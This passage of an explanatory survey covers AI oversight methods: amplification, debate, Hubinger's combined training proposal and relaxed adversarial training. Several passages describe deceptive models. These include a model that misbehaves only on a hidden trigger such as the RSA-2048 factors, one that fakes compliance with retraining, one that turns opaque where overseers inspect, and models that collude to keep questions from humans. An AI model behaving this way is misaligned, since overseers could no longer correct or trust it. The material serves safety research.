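| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up all the values that match a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

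The problems started at size 8 and grew to size 64, increasing each time M predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly. A comparison model that learned from correct answers needed tens of millions of them. Amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to the splitting program, because the second model, which predicts H's steps, generated the rest of the data. This reduced the work a human would have to do, which is the expensive part, but M still had to train on a very large number of answers, and each question took about twice as much computation. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more examples of splitting than these.

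The network task contains a small search of the kind Saunders had in mind. To choose a first step, the program gets one suggestion from M and a second either from M or at random. If both are possible steps, it uses M to estimate how far away each one is and keeps the closer. M therefore learned partly by copying steps that its own estimates had helped to choose. This is harmless in a network with 64 points, because the program can check whether two points are connected. But it shows that a procedure whose final step is pure imitation can easily come to include rating and choosing.

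Christiano and colleagues also say that M may solve a problem in a completely different way from the program that split it into parts. Imitation would at best give us HCH's answers, without anything resembling HCH inside the model. They suspect that in many important applications, instead of using imitation, developers would learn a reward function from Amp(M) and train M to maximise it.

### Training on assembled answers today

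*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to those experiments and cites the 2018 paper as a precedent. In its method, a model answers the parts of a problem, a fixed rule joins the answers, and the model trains on the result before moving on to larger problems. In one task, a small model that could find its way through a single room had to plan routes through chains of rooms. After twelve rounds, it solved 80.9% of mazes with two to thirteen rooms, averaged across sizes. When the model instead trained on its own direct guesses at whole mazes, it never solved one with more than one room.

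They also worked out when assembled answers are worth training on. Let ε be the chance that the model gets at least one part wrong, and ξ the chance that the joined answer would be wrong even if every part were right. The error rate of assembled answers, ρ, then satisfies

ρ ≤ ε + ξ.

Assembled answers are certain to beat the model's direct guesses whenever ε + ξ is below the error rate of those guesses. But ε can grow quickly. Suppose an answer has ten parts, the model gets each part right 90% of the time, and one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong. If the mistakes all fall on the same questions, 90% of the assembled answers are right. If the mistakes are independent, about 35% are right, and if no two fall on the same question, none are. The maze results show the same sensitivity to errors in the parts. A model that started with 79.9% accuracy on single rooms, rather than 99.4%, ended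 at 19.4% on the larger mazes.

Joining correct partial answers can still produce a wrong answer. Shin and colleagues split long additions into blocks, so that 1160 + 2245 becomes 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Joining these gives 33105 instead of 3405. The model reached 33.5% accuracy on sums of 8 to 23 digits when such cases were left in the training data, and 93.7% when a filter removed them. After filtering, it could also do sums of the kind that had been removed, perhaps because it had learned to carry within blocks.

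A filter can't produce an answer that none of the parts contain. In one task, the model had to find the longest run of one repeated symbol, and the joining rule always picked the longer of the two parts' runs. This rule fails on 01111 and 11200, which have runs of four and two but form a run of six when joined. The trained model's accuracy fell close to zero once the true run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either part. This resembles Hubinger's worry about flashes of insight, though a person combining the answers would probably have spotted the run of six.

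The method also worked on more realistic tasks. Shin and colleagues trained a language model to write chains of text-processing commands by joining its answers for single commands. It got 88% of test chains right when it had practised combining all the commands in them, and 46% when it had practised combining none, although it knew each command separately. In another test, models learned to answer questions such as "When did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" by first identifying the person. Every model improved, even though only 45% to 65% of the assembled answers were right in the first round, depending on model size.

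So the training loop works on more than toy problems and can tolerate many wrong answers. But Shin and colleagues supplied the splits and the joining rules, or took them from a dataset, and their models began by learning correct answers to easy questions. The experiments involve no human judgment at any level. They are therefore good evidence about the copying half of amplification but almost none about HCH.

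Other recent systems leave the splitting to the model. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes agents that hand parts of a task to new instances of themselves, which can do the same. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a single model splits a task, solves the pieces and judges whether each piece succeeded. These trees are shaped like HCH, with models in place of all the people. Where models also judge the work, the trees look more like the approval tree. *LADDER* (2025) drops imitation. The model writes easier versions of a problem and practises on them by reinforcement learning, with a check on its solutions. Further practice on variants of each test problem raised its score on a university integration contest from 73% to 90%. Amplification was meant for questions whose answers, unlike those in mathematics, can't be checked this way.

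Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) uses the original name, "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", for the way the company trains its language models. Amplification here means giving the model more computation, for example to reason at length, check its answers or produce several and compare them. The model then learns to reach the improved result directly. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) reports models of up to 671 billion parameters and says the largest needs chains of reasoning 60% shorter than a rival model's, though these are the company's own figures. Hubinger's safety argument doesn't apply to this method, because that argument depends on the end point being a tree of humans.

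Researchers have not settled whether people can split the questions that matter. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says it is an open problem which tasks can usefully be divided. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that some of the pieces will be matters of judgment on which experts disagree. Splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. For instance, engineers might agree on what a tunnel under a river would cost but disagree about how much risk of flooding is acceptable. More subquestions may narrow that disagreement without ending it, and a model that imitates HCH would then learn the opinion of its particular H.

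## The view that debate and amplification are two forms of one method

Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, found it while trying to understand amplification better. In one section of their 2018 paper, they argue that the two methods are approximately equivalent. Hubinger, by contrast, treats them as rivals.

### Matching the parts

Irving and colleagues describe amplification as three modules. The Answerer answers a question, the Questioner breaks a question into subquestions, and the Checker combines the replies into a final answer. In the 2018 amplification experiments, one model served as both Questioner and Checker. Irving and colleagues separate the two so that they can consider training the Questioner differently.

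Each module has a counterpart in debate, as in the dispute where Alice falsely claimed that there are seven primes below 16:

| Amplification | Debate | In the prime dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Answerer | Alice | Gives a count for the range and for each half |
| Questioner | Bob | Picks the half to look at next |
| Checker | Judge | Adds up the counts and tests the last number |

The Questioner and Bob are the loosest match. Bob learns by trying to beat Alice, while the Questioner copies subquestions that people have asked. A person counting primes would routinely ask about both halves, but Bob goes straight to a half with a false count. Debate therefore has two strong models explaining things to a human, while amplification has one strong model helped by two imitations of a human.

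Irving and colleagues suggest changes that would make each method more like the other. Developers could reward the Questioner for subquestions that help the Checker catch the Answerer in a contradiction, which would give amplification a form of self-play. Developers could also train debaters partly on statements written by people, which would add some imitation to debate. Other differences remain, such as feedback on a whole debate rather than on each step, but Irving and colleagues think developers can adjust all of them in either direction.

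### Why the methods are equal in theory

The theoretical case rests on the complexity class PSPACE, which has two equivalent definitions. It is the set of questions that a polynomial-length game can settle, which matches debate, and also the set that a polynomial-depth recursion can settle, which matches amplification. A recursive procedure answers a question by applying itself to smaller questions, much as the human H does with copies of the model M.

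The definitions agree because each process can compute what the other computes. You can use recursion to find out whether Alice can win a game by checking whether she can win from each possible next position, and so on until the game ends. The number of positions may be enormous, but you only need to store the line of play you are examining, so a game of 100 moves requires storing at most about 100 positions at once. Conversely, a game can determine what a recursion would return by having the players dispute one smaller result at a time, as in the prime debate.

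This equality assumes ideal players and an ideal judge, and it may also concern the wrong kind of advantage. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI systems' advantage over people will probably come less from computation than from knowing facts about the world that people haven't learned. If a model recommends a drug because of a pattern it learned from millions of patient records, more computing time wouldn't help a judge who has never seen the records.

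### What is left when amplification uses rewards

In an online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Christiano wrote that he expected to train amplified models with a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning in the long run. With reinforcement learning, M gives two answers to a question, and H asks M subquestions before picking the better answer. Christiano called this very similar to debate. H leads the exchange, whereas in debate the debaters do, but this makes little difference because H can ask M which subquestion to ask next.

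The two methods still differ in what M gains from its replies to subquestions. Suppose H is choosing between the two transit designs and asks what the tunnel would cost. In amplification, M tries to give the estimate that H would pick if the tunnel's cost were the whole question. In debate, the estimate comes from a debater who is defending one of the designs. The debater defending the tunnel gains from a low figure, unless the opponent exposes it. Christiano and colleagues consider this the largest conceptual difference between the methods. It seems to favour amplification, where M has no side to defend.

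But debate is better at choosing which subquestions to train on, and Christiano saw this as its main advantage. In the tree of 29,524 people from the first section, the bottom level has 19,683 people. If one of them makes a mistake, a random path from the top reaches that person about once in 20,000 attempts, so training may never correct the mistake. A debater who knows where the mistake is can reach it in nine steps.

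A debater can also abuse this choice. Wei Dai gave the example of an answer that rests on many weak points. Even if Alice's stated confidence is right on average, she will have overrated some of the points. Bob can ignore half of them, spend twice as long on each of the others, and attack the one she overrated most. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this. He suggested training a model to predict how a debate on each subquestion would end, just as amplification trains a model to predict answers. A judge could then consider all the points instead of only the one Bob chose.

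### Two moves or ten levels

The methods can also differ greatly in how many steps they need. Suppose a person is choosing among 1,024 vacation destinations and can only compare two at a time. A debate needs only two moves, Alice's choice and Bob's reply.

In an amplification tree, the person at the top compares the best destination from one half of the list with the best from the other half. Two more people find those winners in the same way, and so on down to single pairs. For 1,024 destinations, the tree has ten levels and 1,023 comparisons. Doubling the list adds another level to the tree but no moves to the debate. Irving explained in the same discussion that debate can handle questions that branch in very many directions at once.

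The debate takes only two moves because Bob does the searching. If Alice names the second-best destination, only one of the other 1,023 beats it, and Bob will almost certainly miss it if he guesses. The tree doesn't need anyone with Bob's overview, because each person in it compares only two places. Irving and colleagues accept that amplification could get the same advantage by training the Questioner adversarially, so that it goes directly to the destination that beats Alaska.

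Debate also saves no levels when no single example can settle the question. If Alice states the average rainfall of all 1,024 destinations, Bob can't refute her by naming one wet place. They have to keep halving the list, as they did with the primes, which takes ten steps. Irving and colleagues list this as a weakness, since the debate has to get longer as the data grows, even for a simple average.

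How Alice builds her case may affect how hard Bob's search is. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Suppose the claim is false and Alice says that 66 papers support it. At most 49 really do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. If she says that 50 papers support it, she may be wrong about only one, and Bob may have to check all 50.

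*Debate update*, a later post, discusses obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. It describes how they weakened researchers' hope that debaters could show a huge argument to be trustworthy by visiting a few well-chosen parts of it. If debaters can't find the flaws, we may only be able to trust arguments in which a random search would find any flaws. Debate would then lose the advantage that Christiano described, because Bob would choose his path no better than chance.

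### Finding a flaw or recognising one

Wei Dai raised a related question about what the human has to know. Suppose the task is to design a strong cryptosystem, a method for encrypting messages, which includes trying to break each candidate design. With imitative amplification, the human apparently has to know how to split code-breaking into smaller tasks. That seems to require an expert cryptanalyst, and even an expert might be limited to known methods of attack. With debate, or with amplification trained by reinforcement learning, the human only has to recognise an attack that works.

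Christiano disagreed, because an amplified human can copy trial and error. H splits the problem of breaking a cipher into four tasks:

1. Ask M for an attack.
2. Ask M for another one.
3. Make up an attack at random.
4. Compare the three and keep the best.

M then learns to produce whatever H kept. Suppose one random attack in a million works, M copies perfectly, and H always recognises success. After the first round, M succeeds one time in a million. Its success rate then roughly doubles each round, because H gets two attempts from M and keeps the better one. After 20 rounds, the rate is about 65%. This is a good answer to Wei Dai's objection because nobody had to know anything about breaking ciphers.

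But a fake attack that fools H would spread through M's answers in the same way. Christiano acknowledged that splitting the task like this is dangerous for the same reason that reinforcement learning is. He wanted a safer way to split it, and didn't see why finding one should require an expert cryptanalyst. Where only trial and error works, he thought developers would have to make the attempts safe by controlling how the system generates or evaluates them. Saunders made much the same case for searching within imitation a year later.

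A cipher is also an unusually easy case, because anybody can test an attack by checking whether it decrypts a message, whereas a flaw in a transit plan may be hard to recognise even after somebody has pointed it out. Debate and amplification both need a human who can recognise flaws with help, but ordinary amplification also needs that human to be able to ask about them. According to Irving and colleagues, debate assumes that lying to the judge is harder than refuting the lie, while ordinary amplification assumes that lying is harder than asking the question that exposes the lie. A human or an imitation of one has to think of that question. Training the Questioner adversarially removes this extra requirement, but it also removes much of what made amplification look safer.

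Irving didn't think much would be lost. He agreed that amplification seems less adversarial when it is pure imitation, but wrote that neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely heavily on pure imitation. He thought an argument that depends on it can't show that none of amplification's models with the lowest possible loss are bad. Hubinger later argued the opposite, that those models can be trusted because they imitate.

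### When the humans are wrong

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describes more generally what such methods have in common. Both debate and amplification speed up the evaluation of a computation C that would answer a question but is too large to run in full. C is typically a huge tree with human judgments at its leaves. In debate, the debaters choose which branch to follow. In amplification, M learns to predict what a whole branch would return.

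For the final model to be safe, two conditions must hold. First, C and every slightly altered version of it that training might produce must be safe. Second, training must produce one of them. Human error can break the first condition, and then even perfect training won't help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal analyses of debate treat the human judgments as defining what is correct. Such a proof can guarantee that a debate reports C's result faithfully, but if the humans are wrong, that result may be wrong too. Switching from debate to amplification wouldn't fix this, which supports Wei Dai's early impression that the difficulties of the two methods are highly correlated.

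Asking the same question several times makes random mistakes manageable. If people answer wrongly 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five answers is right about 99% of the time. Systematic mistakes are much worse because asking again gives the same wrong answer, so C has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

Debaters may also seek out the judge's systematic mistakes. Suppose a judge always gets the same 1% of comparisons between destinations wrong, and these are scattered at random. In the amplification tree, the best of the 1,024 destinations has to win ten comparisons, which it does about 90% of the time. In the two-move debate, Bob chooses the comparison, and there are about ten destinations that the judge would wrongly prefer to the best one. If Bob knows the judge well, he will name one of them and win. A longer debate would let Alice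 explain the mistake, but she would still have to convince the judge. Debate is efficient because debaters can steer towards the decisive point, but this also lets them steer towards comparisons the judge gets wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly warns that when AI systems do safety research, their mistakes will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

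Irving proposes a partial remedy for human error in a debate where Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Developers assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but don't know which ones. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to that fraction of questions, and he can replace the human's answer to any marked question the debate reaches. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when her case survives every set of errors of that size. The rule would be far too large for Bob to write out, so Irving suggests having a frozen copy of Bob decide whether to mark each question, and checking on a sample of questions that it doesn't mark too many.

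It is unclear which questions ε should be a fraction of. Developers could count the questions that trained debaters bring to people, but these may be strange ones that people mostly get wrong. They could instead count the questions that people normally face, but if there are a million of them and ε is 1%, Bob can mark 10,000. A debate about the tunnel might involve only a few hundred, so he could rewrite every answer that matters, and Alice would lose even when she was right. Wei Dai made this objection with an example about whether computer programs ever stop running.

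He also asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare people's answers with. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this isn't a great option, because the allowance for human error would depend on how much usefulness developers are willing to give up, and people may be wrong more often than it allows.

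## The proposal to train on both at once

Christiano and Irving expected amplification to need some reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Hubinger preferred pure imitation, but in February 2020 he proposed a way to add the reward from debate and still end up at HCH. His proposal grew out of a discussion about whether safe training methods can keep up with ordinary ones.

### Fall behind, or retrain something dangerous

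In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, Kokotajlo (2019) asked how methods like debate and amplification could produce a system as capable as the best unsafe one. ("Prosaic" alignment means making AI systems safe while building them with roughly today's methods.) He conjectured that the strongest systems will combine the best algorithms, training objectives and training environments, and that a system lacking any of these will be much weaker.

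Suppose the best known route to general intelligence is to train giant neural networks on a large collection of video games. Debating in front of a human judge is a different task, so developers who want a debater have two options:

- **Train from scratch.** They use the best algorithms but train only on debates. The system falls behind, and may never be able to debate complicated topics at all.
- **Retrain.** They train on the video games until the system is about as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 80, then retrain it to win debates. But by then it may have goals of its own, and it could learn to play along with the retraining while keeping them.

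Kokotajlo concluded that developers who want to stay competitive would have to build a misaligned system on purpose and then hope to fix it. He softened this after others pointed out that a system trained only to predict text might not have goals, so there would be nothing dangerous to retrain. A later commenter in the same discussion wrote that this has probably turned out to be true of language models. But that comment is only about models trained to predict text, and the dilemma could return if developers then train such a model hard on some other task.

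Hubinger replied that amplification and debate are a bet that text contains enough structure to teach all the high-level thinking developers want, and that developers can do without skills like fine motor control. Christiano doubted that predicting text or copying human demonstrations would be competitive. To resolve the dilemma, he proposed joint training for both purposes from the start. He pictured an agent that acts and a question-answerer that knows everything the agent knows, with every training update improving both.

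Christiano also thought adding the question-answerer afterwards would work badly. The question-answerer couldn't draw on the patterns the agent had learned from its main task, so its answers would be less well informed than the agent's actions. A person relying on those answers couldn't reward the agent properly or tell when it was about to do something catastrophic.

Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, would have played nearly as well if it had also had to learn to answer questions. Christiano said this was an empirical question and split it into two parts. The first is whether a network that plays StarCraft and answers questions needs to be only slightly larger than one that just plays. He thought this was reasonably likely, because the network only has to report information it already has, and he called it a key premise of the whole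 project. The second is whether joint training can find such a network with only slightly more training time, which he thought was probably true.

### One debate, two training signals

Joint training needs a second task besides imitation. In *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, Hubinger (2020) suggests debate because it already comes with a reward. His main change is to make the debaters copies of Amp(M), so each side is a human who can ask M for help. Every argument is then both a move in the debate and an answer from Amp(M) that M can learn to imitate.

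The procedure runs as follows:

1. Developers draw a question from the training set.
2. Amp(M) gives an argument, which includes the answer that this side thinks is right.
3. The developers' software adds the argument to a record, together with a trace of how Amp(M) produced it.
4. Amp(M) says whether the latest argument is a sufficient answer. If it isn't, the other side gives the next argument.
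5. When the debate stops, the judge decides whether the odd-numbered or the even-numbered arguments were more helpful.
6. Training updates M using the debate reward, the distance between M's answers and Amp(M)'s, and a penalty for catastrophic behaviour.

The trace contains enough information for a later debater to examine the computations behind an earlier argument using transparency tools, methods for working out what a neural network is doing internally. If M gave the human a reply that it internally represented as false, an opponent with good enough tools could show this to the judge and win.

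Hubinger includes a rule that decides at random whether a question is worth a person's time, and M stands in for H when it isn't. His example of such a rule comes from *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (2019), his earlier post on amplification ("IDA" stands for iterated distillation and amplification). In it, a second model predicts how good M's answer to each subquestion is, and the procedure spends its effort on the subquestion that M seems likeliest to get wrong. A commenter suggested flipping a biased coin for each subquestion instead, with a higher chance of spending that effort when M's answer looks more doubtful. Hubinger warned that if both models had goals of their own, they could cooperate to keep a particular question from ever reaching a person.

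### The combined loss

The three parts of the update can be written as one loss, which training tries to make as small as possible. The notation below is not Hubinger's, but it follows his description of the parts:

L(M) = Σₜ [ α · d(M(qₜ), aₜ) − β · rₜ · log P(sₜ) ] + γ · C(M)

The sum runs over the arguments in the debate, numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

- qₜ is the request for argument t, including the debate so far.
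- aₜ is the argument that Amp(M) gives, and M(qₜ) is the argument that M gives by itself.
- d is the distance between two texts, which should be small when they mean nearly the same thing.
- sₜ stands for the replies that M gave to H while H was preparing argument t, and P(sₜ) is the probability that M assigned to giving those replies.
- rₜ is the reward, +1 if the side that gave argument t won and −1 if it lost.
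- C(M) is an overseer's estimate of the probability that M will do something catastrophic.
- α, β and γ are weights that developers choose.

The first term makes M's arguments more like those of the amplified human. The second makes M more likely to repeat replies that helped a winner and less likely to repeat those that helped a loser. Multiplying the reward by the logarithm of a probability is one standard way to do this. Simply adding up the rewards wouldn't work, because M is on both sides and one copy's +1 always cancels the other's −1, however good the debate was.

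### One question from start to finish

Rohin Shah liked the basic idea but couldn't follow the details, and asked for a concrete example like the choice between Alaska and Bali. Suppose a traveller leaving in three weeks asks which to visit.

To prepare the first argument, H asks M whether anything might stop the traveller from reaching either place. M replies that the traveller's passport has expired, so H argues for Alaska. The amplified human says this doesn't settle the question, because nobody has checked how long a new passport takes. To prepare the second argument, H asks M this, and M replies that an express passport takes two weeks. H argues for Bali, the amplified human is satisfied, and the judge finds the second argument more helpful.

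| Argument | Amp(M) | M by itself | Distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alaska, because your passport has expired | Bali, because it's warmer | 0.8 | −1 |
| 2 | Bali, because an express passport takes two weeks and you leave in three | Bali, because you can renew your passport | 0.3 | +1 |

If α is 1, the imitation term is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. Most of it comes from the first argument, so its strongest effect is to train M to open with Alaska and the expired passport. But that argument lost, so the reward term makes M less likely to tell H that the passport has expired, even though it has. The two terms conflict because M is trained to imitate every argument, including the losing ones.

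Over many debates, the reward should fix this. In a later debate, M might tell the first human that the passport has expired and that a new one takes two weeks. H would then open with Bali, and M would learn to copy an opening that can withstand an objection. The debate reward improves M's help, which improves Amp(M), and M's own answers then improve because M imitates Amp(M). But like ordinary debate, this works only if true and complete replies win more often than misleading ones.

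The last term, C(M), requires the overseer to estimate whether M would do something terrible in any situation it might encounter, including situations that never came up in training.

### The penalty for catastrophic behaviour

Hubinger takes this term from his earlier post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which builds on a proposal by Christiano. The term requires only that M always behave "acceptably". Honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting are both acceptable. M can satisfy this term by being useless, so the other terms have to make it useful.

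Training M to behave acceptably on ordinary examples isn't enough, because a rare failure may never show up in them. Suppose M behaves acceptably in all n training steps and developers then use it for m steps under exactly the same conditions. If they start out considering every failure rate equally likely, the probability of at least one failure in use is

m / (n + m + 1).

After a million flawless training steps, the risk is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps but 50% over the next million. These figures are for the easy case, in which M isn't trying to hide anything.

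In adversarial training, an adversary, usually another model, searches for inputs that make M misbehave, and M is penalised when it does. But a deceptive model could wait for an input that the adversary can't produce. Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a published number which is the product of two very large primes. Nobody is known to have found those primes, but someone may publish them one day. A model that behaves badly only when it sees them would pass every test and might still misbehave in use.

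Relaxed adversarial training makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a situation instead of producing one. It could say "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer would judge how M would behave if it saw such a text. The penalty is roughly

C(M) ≈ max over D of P(D) · P(M behaves unacceptably | D),

where D is a description and P(D) is the probability that M meets a situation of that kind in use. If the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that M will see the factors and a 90% chance that it would then misbehave, this description gives a penalty of 0.18. An adversary that had to find the factors itself would have given no penalty at all.

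To arrive at the 90%, the overseer has to look inside M and find the part that would respond to the factors. Hubinger's overseer is Amp(M), which he hopes will have any information M has about a trigger, since M is part of it. But if M is deceptive, the human is using a deceptive model to help inspect itself. He therefore proposes using an older version of M that developers still trust as the overseer. If developers save 1,024 versions, the overseer can find where the bad behaviour entered by halving the range ten times, and developers can retrain from just before that point.

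Training M on the overseer's estimate could prevent deception from developing, which is better than detecting it afterwards. However, Hubinger also warns that M could learn to satisfy the overseer without being safe, by becoming harder to understand in just the places the overseer inspects. The penalty adds another assessor with much the same weakness as a human rater.

### How to combine the terms

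Hubinger suggests three ways to combine imitation with the debate reward. The weighted sum in the formula above is the simplest, and developers can adjust the balance between the two by changing α and β.

Developers could instead make M win as often as possible while keeping the imitation loss below a fixed limit. M could then depart slightly from the amplified human when doing so helps it win. Whether this is safe depends on how the departure is measured. "The tunnel will flood" and "The tunnel will not flood" differ by one word, so they would be almost the same answer under a crude measure of distance.

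The remaining option is to make imitation part of the reward, for example by giving each side rₜ − α · d(M(qₜ), aₜ). The disadvantage is that M can then also earn more by steering the human towards arguments that are easy to predict, whereas in the weighted sum the imitation term only moves M's answer towards the human's. Both sides could gain from dull, simple arguments, so the debate would no longer be zero-sum. Hubinger's survey mentions a similar risk for ordinary amplification, where a model that plans ahead might give simpler, less useful help so that the human is easier to imitate.

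### Two ways back to amplification

Hubinger wants training to end at HCH because he thinks a tree of humans is easier to reason about than two expert debaters. The first way to get there is annealing, where developers could start with β at 1 and lower it steadily to zero over, say, 100,000 updates, after which debate has no influence on M. They could instead lower α and end with pure debate, or stop anywhere in between.

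The second way is to shorten the debates. If every debate stops after one argument, there is no opponent to beat and M only imitates Amp(M). Developers can force this near the end of training, but Hubinger hopes that it will partly happen by itself. When the amplified human gives good answers, the debate will usually end after the first argument. When amplification isn't working, the debate will continue and M will get more training from the reward.

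This feature is elegant, but it relies on the amplified human knowing when an answer is good enough. A convincing but false opening would end the debate before anybody could object, and M would learn to copy it. One commenter pointed out that if M is weak, the amplified human may instead never be satisfied, and the debate may never end. Limiting the number of arguments would prevent endless debates, but it wouldn't stop the amplified human from accepting convincing falsehoods. Developers could at least require two or more arguments on a random sample of questions, to see how often an opponent overturns an opening that the amplified human had accepted.

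With either route, Hubinger thinks the procedure is about as likely to be outer aligned as pure imitation. The debate reward is there to help M reach the end point. Shah suggested two reasons for wanting this help. Some tasks, like Atari games, suit reinforcement learning and could teach M useful skills quickly. Alternatively, M might be too weak to imitate perfectly, in which case imitation can reward the wrong thing, as with Christiano's robot that drops its blocks. Hubinger said he had the second reason in mind.

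But annealing eventually removes the debate reward. If practice at debate hasn't made M good enough to copy the amplified human by then, developers would have to keep some of that reward, and they couldn't say that training ends at HCH.

### A human who won't play paper

Shah doubted that the honest equilibrium hoped for in ordinary debate carries over to debates where each debater is a human advised by M. M may be trying to win, but the humans don't behave as if the game were zero-sum.

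His example is a person who plays rock-paper-scissors on M's advice but dislikes paper. When M recommends paper, the person plays rock instead one time in three. To be unbeatable, the person has to play each move a third of the time, so M has to allow for the bias. If M recommends paper with probability p, the person plays it with probability 2p/3. This has to equal 1/3, so p is 1/2. The person then plays rock against M's advice 1/6 of the time, so M should recommend rock only 1/6 of the time.

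| Move | M's best advice | What the person plays |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 50% | 33% |
| Scissors | 33% | 33% |
| Rock | 17% | 33% |

M's best advice differs from what it would play itself, so M's equilibrium has changed. Shah noted that this may also conflict with imitation. The amplified human plays each move a third of the time, and the imitation term trains M to do the same. But if M recommends each move a third of the time, the person plays rock 44% of the time, scissors 33% and paper 22%. An opponent who always plays paper will then win 44% of the games and lose 33%. If M then imitates this pattern, paper becomes rarer in every round and eventually disappears.

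The same could happen in a real debate. Suppose H finds it rude to question an opponent's figures, and one time in three ignores M's advice to do so. M could make up for this by giving the advice more often, but imitating H would train it to question figures less often.

Hubinger wasn't very worried, because he mostly wants training to end at amplification, where the debate equilibrium matters less. He also expected M and Amp(M) to become nearly the same in the limit in most cases, so that developers who annealed towards debate could still recover its equilibrium. The first reply is reasonable, but the second doesn't work for the person in Shah's example, because M and the amplified human agree exactly only if M never recommends paper. If developers anneal all the way to debate, imitation no longer affects training, and M can go back to recommending paper half the time. Even then, if the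 person ignored recommendations of paper more than half the time, no advice could make them play all three moves equally often.

As another possible defence, Shah suggested that anybody trustworthy enough to be H wouldn't distort good advice. This would make the example harmless, but developers would have to make one more assumption about H.

### Do the two sides oppose each other?

Another commenter doubted that the reward would teach the odd and even turns to oppose each other. If a right answer could convince the judge, M will earn reward for giving it on any turn, so it may learn to give the same answer every time. The commenter thought training would mostly produce a model good at ending debates and matching the human's response.

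Agreement between the two sides is fine when the answer is right, as when Alice and Bob both say Hawaii. It is more of a problem when the answer is convincing but wrong, because one side then needs to attack it. The zero-sum reward favours an attack, since a side that exposes the error should beat a side that repeats it. But M will learn to attack only if some debates already contain attacks, and the procedure just asks each human what argument they would give next. A human who agrees with the previous argument will probably say so. Developers could instead ask every second human for the strongest objection, which would be closer to the original game.

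### Hubinger's assessment of safety and cost

When Hubinger made the proposal, he called its inner alignment "still quite questionable" because it depends so much on the available transparency tools. In his survey four months later, he considered the more general method of adding any reinforcement learning task to amplification and used this proposal as the example.

He sees arguments in both directions. M earns reward only when it helps a human do well, so it has to learn to present what it knows in a way people can use. This could make M easier to oversee. But M is also learning to change what people do, and tricking them is one way to do that.

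The reward also makes it harder to check that M is myopic. In Hubinger's sense, a myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, without regard to the output's consequences. Such a model would have no reason to deceive anyone now for a later gain. Pure imitation fits this definition well, but a debater gains by planning several arguments ahead. Annealing removes the reward for planning ahead, though M may continue to do it.

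The survey also covers a version with two models, which is closer to what Christiano described. One model is an agent that learns by reinforcement. The other, M, imitates Amp(M) and also learns to help the human predict what the agent will do. After training, developers discard the agent and use only M. Because M's extra task is only prediction, M should be easier to check for myopia. But developers have to train two models, and a deceptive agent could do damage before they discard it, for example by choosing its actions to influence M's training.

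Hubinger expects the two training signals to help each other. A debate ends in a single verdict, which gives little information about which of M's replies were good, while imitation gives M something to learn from every argument. The debate reward can teach M to handle long tasks in which it is hard to tell which step mattered, and imitation alone may not be able to teach this.

Running the debates requires extra judgments, however. In a debate of six arguments, the amplified human must produce six arguments, decide six times whether to continue, and give a verdict. That is 13 judgments for six arguments that M can imitate, or about twice as many per argument as in pure imitation, not counting any oversight. If a real person made all 13 and each took five minutes, one debate would take over an hour. If M stood in for the person 99 times out of 100, a debate would take less than a minute of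 human time on average, but M would then learn mostly from its own judgment of what to argue and when to stop.

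## Can an honest debater always win?

In Hubinger's combined training, the debate reward makes M a better helper only if true and complete arguments usually win. Irving and colleagues proved that an honest debater can always win on PSPACE questions, but their proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2019 and 2020, Barnes, Christiano and others at OpenAI had people play the debate game to see what happens when debaters are more limited.

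### Debates about physics problems

The team chose tricky physics problems. One person defended the right answer and another a wrong one, and both knew more physics than the judge. The team hired its first judges online, but they often paid little attention, so it began screening candidates. According to *Debate update*, the team's post about its findings, a judge had to get all five questions right on a reasoning test and at least one easy physics problem wrong. Such a judge could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problem alone.

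When the debaters could write whatever they liked, dishonest debaters often avoided being caught. They could ignore a criticism, pretend it was about something else, or insist that the real mistake was in the other argument. Barnes told Filan that a more careful judge wouldn't necessarily fix this. If two physicists accuse each other of a mistake in a problem you don't understand, you can't tell which accusation to follow up.

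The debaters can tell which disputed claims matter, so the team let them decide. Under the new rules, both debaters list claims in each round and object to each other's. A debater can give up a few points to choose which disputed claim the next round will be about, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Suppose a debater loses one point for each choice and gains ten for winning. If Alice's argument has a flaw four rounds down, Bob can give up four points to reach it and still finish six ahead. If her argument is sound, he keeps losing points and never finds a flaw. Without the penalty, he could keep returning to a pointless question until the debate ended in a draw.

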